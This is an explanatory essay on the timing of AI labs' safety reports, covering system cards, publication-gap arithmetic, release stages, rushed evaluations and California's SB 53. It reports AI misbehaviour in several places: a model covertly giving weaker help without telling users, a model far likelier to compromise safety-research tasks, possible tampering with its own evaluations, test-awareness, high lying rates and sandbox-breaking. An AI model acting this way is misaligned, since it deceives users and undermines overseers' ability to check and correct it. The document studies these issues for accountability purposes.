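# When AI labs publish safety test results: before, at or after a model's release

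## What do labs publish about a model's safety, and how is the gap measured?

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving the user or working around a restriction. They publish some of the results, sometimes on the day the model is released and sometimes weeks later. Other reports never come out. The publication gap is the number of days from a model's release to the publication of its safety results. It can be hard to measure because a model usually reaches people in stages and a report can change after it goes online. The same lab can therefore look prompt or late depending on which dates are used.

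### The documents

Researchers proposed the model card in 2018 as a short, readable document on what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Meta later argued that the risk comes from the whole system (the data, the model and the product around it) and not from the model alone, which led to the system card. A typical system card covers the system's intended use, details of the model and its data, evaluation results, and known limitations and biases.

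Labs have never agreed on what to call their safety reports. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Google publishes model cards, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". Meta has a library of 22 system cards, but they mostly explain things like how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. Because the names are inconsistent, for measuring the gap "system card" means any document in which a developer reports safety test results for a particular model and its safeguards.

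System cards are also no longer short. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examined 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, is more than 245 pages long. It opens with the training data and the release decision. About thirty pages then cover the risks included in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. This is the company's safety framework, a published policy on which risks a developer tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. These pages include expert red teaming (specialists try to get dangerous help from the model), a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols, and an assessment of whether it could speed up AI research. The alignment assessment, on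 whether the model behaves as its makers intend, takes up about ninety pages and covers reckless actions, honesty, deliberate underperformance on tests, and whether the model recognises that it is being tested. The card then has a long section on the model's possible welfare, followed by ordinary capability benchmarks, staff impressions, and an appendix on matters such as child safety and political bias.

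The card's cybersecurity section is only seven pages long, even though Anthropic withheld the model from general sale largely because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic described those capabilities in detail in a technical blog post and covered misalignment risk in depth in a separate risk update. The model's safety results are therefore spread across at least three documents, and the card's publication date may not apply to the others.

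A risk report assesses the danger that a developer's models pose. It may cover several models at once, and it appears on its own schedule. Anthropic publishes these reports regularly under its framework. If it then releases a model "significantly more capable" than the ones they covered, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis, in the system card or elsewhere. The two kinds of document rely on each other. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, concludes that catastrophic risk from misalignment remains low and refers the reader to a risk report from August.

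California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. A system card can serve as this report.

Outside evaluators write reports too. Sometimes the developer summarises their findings in its own card, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview with the work of Andon Labs and Eleos AI Research, and sometimes the evaluators publish separately. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated OpenAI. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), their report describes its scope, methods, evidence and access limits, and how much the redactions matter. OpenAI could still redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. METR's wider Frontier Risk Report discloses that some supporting context is missing, but doesn't always show where. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also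 discusses giving the developer a limited period to point out factual errors, which is sensible but delays publication by days.

### From training to general availability

During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots), and tests some of them. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use the model for their work. A limited release gives access to selected outside organisations or customers. A preview opens the model to outside users under a label such as "experimental" or "preview", before the developer calls it final. At general availability, any eligible customer can use the model as a finished product. Updates follow, and some have their own reports. For example, OpenAI published its results for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*.

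Models can skip release stages or go through two at once. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal alignment review to make sure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. The system card is dated 7 April, six weeks later, and by then Anthropic had decided to give the model only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, so despite its name, Mythos Preview was a limited release. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google also gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, with wider availability to follow. Anthropic's later *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while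 organisations have to apply for Mythos.

### Tested, published, complete

People who argue about a late report often mix up three separate questions: whether anyone tested the model before release, whether the public could read the results by then, and whether the published report contained what a reader needed.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR all tested the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. This doesn't establish whether the results came out before launch, on the day, a month later or never, or whether the testers had the same model as customers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic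 released. If so, the difference errs on the side of caution for that one capability, but a reader would still want to know about it, and a difference in the other direction would matter much more.

Completeness is harder to judge, because nobody outside the lab has the full list of tests. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful, and that developers may run even the same benchmark with different tools or settings. A report may also rely on older ones. In its GPT-5.2 update, OpenAI describes the safety approach as "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so readers need those cards too for a full account.

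The publication gap measures only when the public could read the results, relative to the model's release. A lab that posts a three-page summary on launch day has a gap of zero, while a lab that publishes a thorough report three weeks later has a gap of 21 days. A smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that a lab's safety work is better overall.

### The arithmetic

The definition is a subtraction:

publication gap = publication date − date of the release event

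The gap is positive if the results come out after the release event, zero if they come out on the same day, and negative if they come out before it. Any statement of the gap has to name the release event, as in "20 days after the start of the preview".

In a hypothetical timeline, a lab starts using a model internally on day 0, gives it to partner companies on day 20, opens a public preview on day 42, publishes its safety report on day 62 and makes the model generally available on day 90.

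| Release event (invented) | Day of event | Gap to the report on day 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use begins | 0 | 62 days |
| Partners get access | 20 | 42 days |
| Preview opens | 42 | 20 days |
| General availability | 90 | −28 days |

All four numbers are correct. A critic could truthfully write that the lab ran the model for two months before publishing anything, and the lab could truthfully reply that it published four weeks before the launch. The two gaps differ by 90 days because the two release events are 90 days apart, and the publication date doesn't affect that difference. Had the lab published on day 30 instead, the gaps would have been 30 and −60 days, which also differ by 90. A comparison between two labs therefore only works if both gaps start from the same kind of event, and labs and their critics do dispute which event counts as the release.

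Some gaps are undefined. Mythos Preview has a gap of 42 days from internal use to the date on its card, but its gap from general availability is undefined because Anthropic decided against that stage. Missing reports are easier to mishandle. If a lab released a model 100 days ago and has published nothing, we know only that the gap will exceed 100 days if the report ever comes. Averaging only the reports that exist leaves out the worst cases and makes labs look more prompt than they are.

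The other half of the subtraction has its own trouble, because a report can have three dates: the one on its cover, the day it went online, and the day of its last revision. The gap should run to the day on which the public could first read the results. The cover date is usually the best evidence for that day, but it is only what the developer typed on the front page, and a careful outsider would check it against a dated announcement or a web archive. (The archive helps in one direction only. A first capture on the 12th proves that the file was online by the 12th, and it may have been there for a week.)

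Revisions to system cards are common enough to matter. Anthropic revised the Mythos Preview card on 8 April, a day after the cover date. It fixed typos, removed a quotation that had come from a different model, and corrected the findings of Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June and lists corrections from 11 June, including to charts labelled with the wrong model's name.

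Even small revisions like these can distort the measured gap in either direction. A lab that corrects a typo six months after launch appears to have published six months late if the revision date is treated as the publication date. If the cover date is used for everything in the file, a test result that the lab quietly adds six months after launch appears to have been there from the start. The only safe method is to date each result by the first version that contains it, which requires the developer to keep a changelog or someone else to keep the old versions.

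### What *Evaluation Cards* would have evaluators disclose

Outsiders could skip most of this work if evaluators reported the dates. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting AI evaluations, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. One item on its reporting checklist covers the timeline from running an evaluation to releasing its results, which audiences received the results at each stage, and what that order implies for interpretation or governance.

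This timeline starts at the test rather than at the model's release, so it captures a delay that the publication gap misses. If the lab in the invented example finished its tests on day 10, it published the results 52 days later, whichever release event is used to measure the gap. A lab could also withhold an alarming result for months, publish it on launch day and have a gap of zero. The part about audiences matters because unpublished findings may still have been shared. In the example, a government institute, the lab's board and its partner companies may all have read the findings before the public could on day 62.

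In nearby items on the checklist, Reuel and colleagues ask whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether the reported results come from a different version than the released one. They ask what legal or strategic constraints limited publication, and how the evaluators dealt with the "file-drawer" risk that unwelcome results go unpublished. They also ask where the current authoritative version of the report is, or when and where it will appear if there is none yet, and whether it can be corrected after publication. With honest answers and the model's release dates, a reader could work out every gap in the table above.

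Nobody is required to follow the checklist yet, and Reuel and colleagues say explicitly that it is not a finished standard. Its items are candidates for a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions until they converge. Reuel and colleagues also built a working platform that covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it includes only the items that evaluators are likely to have published already. A history of who saw each result and when is probably not among them. Adding a field to the platform also doesn't ensure that evaluators disclose the information. The field for a link to an evaluation's preregistration, the plan that its makers post in advance, is empty for every benchmark in the collection.

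## Why does it matter whether results come out before, with or after release?

The timing of test results affects what readers can do with them. Before release, readers can object to the release or prepare for the model. At release, they can decide whether and how to use it. Afterwards, they can mainly check the developer's claims, push for corrections and work out who was to blame if something went wrong. A month's delay makes almost no difference to some readers but seriously limits what others can do.

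### What each reader can do

Security teams probably lose the most when results come late. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the people who defend that software want to know before attackers get the model, so they have time to patch and to watch for attacks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. A model can meet this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, which was enough time to brief a security team but not to fix much software. It published a safety overview with the release, describing how it had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

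Defenders had a much longer warning about Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Anthropic dated the Mythos Preview card 7 April, and the public first got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later, on 9 June. But the early results were for a different model, so nobody could use them to judge how well Fable 5's own safeguards would hold up.

A regulator can attach conditions to a release, or try to stop it, only if it learns of the danger beforehand. It may not need a public report, since a developer can brief it in private. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that, even before a large training run starts, companies could tell the public or trusted partners how capable they expect the model to be and what risks they foresee.

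After release, the options for dealing with a danger are less precise. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes an emergency US export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to make sure it complied. Simula doesn't connect the order to the timing of the system card, but the episode shows how disruptive it can be to act on a danger once a model has customers.

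Business customers mostly decide whether to use a model at release or later. ISED, Canada's industry department, argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that clear evaluation reports help readers compare systems and make informed decisions about deploying them. If there is no report on launch day, a cautious customer can wait for one, unless its software vendor has already switched it to the new model. Even a system card published on time has limits. In its 2026 report on AI in Norway, Simula concluded that nobody should treat system cards as independent safety assurance, and that organisations with high-risk uses need independent tests in their own setting.

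Independent researchers can't compare models whose results are missing. In early 2025 the research nonprofit FAR.AI examined how labs report dangerous capabilities before and after adding safeguards, in a paper called *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. The paper notes that OpenAI had rated the model behind its Deep Research tool "medium" risk but had only promised a system card, so researchers had the rating without the evidence for it.

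Forecasters, who estimate how fast capabilities and risks are growing, can tolerate a delay of weeks better than most readers if the results include the test date. They can still plot a result correctly when it comes out a month late, but they may miss a jump in capabilities or risks if the lab never publishes it.

Few members of the public will read a 300-page card, so most depend on journalists, researchers and campaigners to read it for them. These readers can mobilise opposition if the results come out before release, warn people about particular uses if they come out at release, and explain what people have been using if they come out later.

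### Finishing and recording the tests

A developer that has to publish its results by the day of release must by then decide which tests count and which version of the model they cover, run the tests, interpret the results, and write down its conclusion. Without a deadline, any of these steps can be delayed. After release, staff who have moved on to the next model may leave an ambiguous result half-analysed and later remember the evidence as stronger than it was.

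Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company decides which safety standard applies to a model. Specialist teams test the model and summarise their findings, another team reviews the summary, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO make the decision. Anthropic could do all of this in private, but publication gives outsiders a fixed text to hold the company to. For example, in the system card for the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Readers therefore knew to expect one for Opus 4.6, and it came out a few days after the launch.

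The record needs enough detail to be useful. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, argue that the public should be able to see what developers' dangerous-capability tests measure, how the developers run them and how the results affect decisions. They propose a reporting standard that starts with chemical and biological tests.

All of this reasoning is based on incentives. A deadline also sets when testing must end but not how much must be done, so a developer in a hurry can comply by testing less.

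### Finding errors while the decision can still change

For an outsider's correction to change a decision, the developer must first publish its results. Someone with the right knowledge must then read the right page and notice a problem, and the criticism must reach people who can act on it while they can still undo what they have done.

All of this happened within about two days of Claude Fable 5's release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that outsiders took only hours to find a paragraph in the 319-page system card about requests for help with cutting-edge AI development. Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with these requests without telling the user, whereas Anthropic's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology openly switch the user to a less powerful model. The paragraph, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops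 helping you, you'll never know*, gives examples such as building the systems used to train large models and designing the chips those models run on.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the secrecy angered even people who usually side with the company on safety. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the restriction visible, but kept it in place. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that he would have preferred the company to drop it.

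After release, the critics found a design choice rather than a faulty test result. Anthropic could still reverse the choice quickly because it runs the model on its own servers. If the card had come out a month after launch, users might have gotten weakened answers for that month without knowing it. When a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the developer can do little to reverse such a choice after release because it can't recall the copies.

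Readers can find a suspicious paragraph in hours, but a systematic review takes longer and turns up different problems. Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers examined how open the card was, whether outsiders could verify its claims, and how Anthropic presented the results, but they didn't test the models.

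Simula reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or unpublished methods, and others require very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't get.

The reviewers were most critical of how Anthropic presented results that had got worse. Anthropic disclosed these results, but in Simula's view it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. The card includes a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour. Sevenfold could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%, so readers can't tell from the ratio alone how often this happens. The new model and its safeguards were also worse at handling conversations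 about self-harm and at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads.

The review also criticises the hidden safeguard and Anthropic's decision to stop disclosing certain details about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test answers during training. Simula still rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google on contamination disclosure and on comparisons with competitors' models. It found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

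Anthropic does not appear to have answered the review publicly, although it had already stopped keeping the safeguard secret. The criticism about framing is partly a matter of judgement, since a company that publishes an unwelcome number has done the most important part. But the reviewers could notice that a disclosure had disappeared only because they had older cards for comparison. They also depended on what Anthropic chose to include, and reviewers working this way can't find a test that the developer ran but left out.

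### Evidence for the next law

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments that want to regulate AI. AI changes so quickly that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Singer and colleagues present California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. Companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management methods and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write later laws. Singer and colleagues trace this "trust but verify" approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for state policy without endorsing any particular bill. SB 53 has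 since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

The Carnegie report, a guide to making this approach work, is sympathetic to it but still says that California should go beyond SB 53 and needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher. It concludes that a law built on disclosure doesn't deal adequately with catastrophic risk, because companies only have to disclose their intentions, not demonstrate that their safety measures work. The advocacy group ARI makes a related point in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), quoting the California report's own warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". That report uses the example of the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is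 available.

These critics accept that evidence is useful but doubt that it is enough. On timing, a bigger problem is that legislatures work over months and years, so a system card published three weeks late will still be available when they debate the next bill. The evidence dilemma is therefore a good reason to publish eventually, keep dated versions and include the bad results, but only a weak reason to insist on publishing on launch day. The exception is when officials move fast, as they did with Fable 5, because outsiders then need the results within days to judge an emergency order.

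### Don't private tests protect users just as well?

Publishing test results doesn't in itself make anyone safer if the lab tests well and acts on what it finds. If a lab discovers that its model gives useful help with making a virus more dangerous, it can add a filter before launch, and the filter works whether or not the lab writes about it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes how developers can test a model, fix problems and test again before they decide on a release. They can do all of this without publishing the results.

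But outsiders can't tell that lab from one that tested badly, ignored the results or never tested. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* gives a median guess that GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, was for at least two months the leading model on biology tasks with potential for misuse and had undergone no safety evaluations. Without a published report, readers have no good way to tell whether OpenAI skipped the tests or ran them and kept the results private.

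A private test may be excellent even though nobody can check it. An auditor or a government institute could also check the results confidentially, and might do it better than the public, because it could see details that are too dangerous to publish. The need for checking doesn't determine when to publish either, since people can check a report just as well three weeks after launch. Until then, though, users have to take the developer's word for the results.

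Publishing results doesn't guarantee that anyone can verify them, as Simula found with Anthropic's benchmarks. Even a correct result may not mean much outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult for researchers to make results informative beyond the specific settings they test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

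The case for early publication rests on what readers could do with the results, not on any documented harm traced to a late report. Such a harm could have happened without anyone noticing the connection. To trace it, an investigator would have to show that a person or organisation would have acted differently with the missing information, and that this would have prevented the damage. The Fable 5 episode comes closest to showing a benefit from a card at launch, but the harm it spared users was weakened answers, not injury or a cyberattack.

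### Does a deadline lead to hurried tests?

If a company has already announced a launch date and must publish its safety results by then, testing is the easiest thing to cut. The people who understand the tests usually also have to write them up, so some of the time they spend writing a 300-page card is time they could have spent looking for problems.

Labs were hurrying before any US law set such a deadline. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for a newer model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had also committed to training its models further to test how dangerous someone could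 make them, for example in biology, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly plausible, because software can now run in hours tests that people once did by hand. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the specialised tests, which need custom data and outside experts. Readers could see this gap in OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, which gave a result from this kind of test only for the older GPT-4o.

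The Decoder attributes the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. No law in the US or UK set a deadline for publication, so a legal deadline can't have caused the rush.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that outside testers are still short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, which is at most six working days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra, a more capable model, but SecureBio ended up with four, even after it had reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice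 before a public release.

These figures are for outsiders, and the labs' own staff may have had the models for much longer. But there are signs that staff work under pressure too. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic admitted that it used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations and to fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could in principle have tampered with the tests meant to catch it. Anthropic judged that this wasn't a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

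Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies have all the bargaining power. If he is right, dropping the publication deadline wouldn't give them much more time. A developer required to publish by release can also postpone the release, though competition discourages delay. The objection that a deadline rushes evaluators still has force when the launch date is fixed.

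One partial remedy is to publish how long the testing took. In its principles for assessing models, SecureBio commits to disclosing how long it had access to a model and to saying publicly if that access was insufficient. Readers can then give less weight to a reassuring result from a four-day test.

Another option is to regulate the length of testing directly. annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that a developer file a fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before staff may use that version for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, and the auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. Testing faster wouldn't shorten the wait, though a developer could still use the time badly. The initial 10 days is also well short of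 the 20 business days in AEF-1.

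## What have labs promised about timing, and what do laws require?

In July 2023 several AI companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on their most powerful new models, but they set no deadline. At a summit in Seoul ten months later, companies made further promises but set a deadline only for their safety policies. Since the start of 2026, California has required developers to publish a report by the day they let outsiders use a new frontier model. The European Union's code of practice also sets a deadline, but the report goes to regulators, and the public may never see it.

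### Promises without a date

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight voluntary commitments by AI companies. In the sixth, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The company may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

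The commitment has no deadline, so a company that published its report a year after the release would still have complied. The introduction comes closer to setting one. It describes a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public", and explains that this means testing them and "making the results of those assessments public". This suggests that the results should come out before the release, so a critic could argue that a late report goes against the spirit of the document. It wouldn't break the document's terms, though, because "before" applies to making the product safe and the introduction isn't one of the eight commitments.

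The commitments also cover only models more powerful overall than any already released at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The sixth covers only public releases, so a company that gives a model to a few dozen partners could reasonably argue that it owes no report yet. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and it isn't clear whether a state law on catastrophic risk is enough to end a promise that also covers bias.

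The Seoul commitments of May 2024 set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, but not for publishing test results. Sixteen companies from the US, China, the Middle East and Europe signed them on the summit's opening day. The companies promised, in the UK government's words, "public transparency on their approaches to frontier AI safety". Those without a safety framework also agreed to publish one before the next summit, the AI Action Summit, according to the UK government's closing announcement. A company can publish a framework long before a given model exists, so a signatory could meet the Seoul deadline and still publish its test results late, or not at all.

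xAI missed even that deadline. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that xAI published a draft in February 2025 that was mostly placeholders, and a more complete version in August, six months late. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks how AI companies change or break their safety policies, so hers is a critic's account.

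### What the labs' own frameworks add

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies twelve companies with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the twelve against 65 weighted criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements. Commitments that companies made voluntarily can therefore become the standard for a legal complaint.

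OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to publishing details of its risk assessments in system cards or other reporting "when a model launches". That implies a publication gap of about zero, but OpenAI doesn't define a launch. If it gives a model to selected customers in June and to everyone in July, either date could qualify. OpenAI also doesn't specify how much detail it will publish.

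According to Gallagher, Google has promised to run evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google can run an evaluation without publishing it, and that difference was central to a dispute in February 2026. Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run extra evaluations and that these showed the launch was safe.

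Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that model, and that users had therefore spent seven days with a frontier model whose safety results nobody outside Google could read. The inference is plausible but unproven. Even if she is right, Google may have kept its promise, because it had promised to test and says it did.

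xAI's framework of August 2025 had a rule on release: the company wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it writes and runs code. The argument is over whether xAI should have released the model at all, and an outsider needs the score to have it.

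Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has timing clauses that depend on the kind of release. Anthropic chose a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's law, and Gallagher reports that it published this framework shortly before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI similarly designates its Frontier Governance Framework for compliance with California's law and keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

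A company can have an innocent reason to do this. It may want to revise its methods often, or try something more ambitious than the law requires, without every experimental sentence becoming enforceable. But as a result, the more demanding promises can end up in the document with less legal force.

### California's deadline

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or an existing one it has substantially modified. This deadline is strict, with no grace period, but the law is much narrower than SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California state committee, in an analysis for the State Assembly, described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach".

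To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition has one exception, for a third party that receives the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore send a model to METR or a government institute for testing without starting the clock. Use by the developer's own staff doesn't start it either, because staff aren't a third party. (The law defines an "affiliate" but not a "third party", so the position of a sister company is less clear.)

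The definition doesn't mention previews, general availability or the number of users. In the invented timeline from the first section, a lab gave its model to partner companies on day 20, opened a preview on day 42, published its report on day 62 and made the model generally available on day 90. If the partners used the model in their business, the report was due by day 20 and came 42 days late. If they were mainly evaluating it, the report was due by day 42 and came 20 days late. In either case, publishing 28 days before general availability wouldn't be a defense.

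Partners often both use an unreleased model and help evaluate it. A security company might use one to find flaws in its own software, for example, and give the developer feedback that helps with evaluation. The law classifies access by its "primary purpose" but gives no test for determining that purpose, which leaves a developer some room to call an early release an evaluation.

The phrase "substantially modified" gives developers even more discretion, because the law doesn't define it. Instead, each large developer must set its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new report, publish them in its framework, and follow them. OpenAI's framework has no numerical threshold. It lists events that may prompt lighter tests, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that the risks have materially changed, and those tests help OpenAI decide whether it needs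 to update its report.

### What the report has to contain

Every developer that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report. It has to include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items is a safety test result, but the release date is useful for measuring the publication gap because the developer has to state it in writing.

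Only large frontier developers must publish safety results. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A well-funded startup with little revenue could train one of the most capable models in the world and have to publish only the items in the first list.

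SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Many results in today's system cards fall outside this definition. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 and its safeguards had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm, which SB 53 probably wouldn't have required.

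In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to report a wide range of results but set no date for doing so. California's SB 53 sets a date, but it covers a much narrower range and requires only summaries. Those summaries cover assessments that the developer conducted "pursuant to" its own framework, so a developer whose framework commits it to fewer assessments has to report less, though it may publish more than the minimum.

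A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The redaction clause does not allow it to delay the report. If a biology result is too dangerous to publish, the developer can redact it, but the rest of the report is still due on the day of deployment.

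California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The office restricts access to these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. A lab could therefore comply with the law while using a powerful model internally for months before publishing anything about it.

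### Who can enforce it

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report on time, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

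Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so customers who relied on a late report can't, and neither can campaign groups. The law doesn't add a daily fine for lateness, although a court could presumably treat a three-month delay as more severe than a three-day one.

The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These reports could give the Attorney General information that outsiders lack. An employee on the testing team, for example, would know if the developer had run a test and left it out of the card.

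By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who the law covers. The review doesn't have to cover "deploy" or "substantially modified", which determine when a report is due. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

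### Europe's deadline is for the regulator

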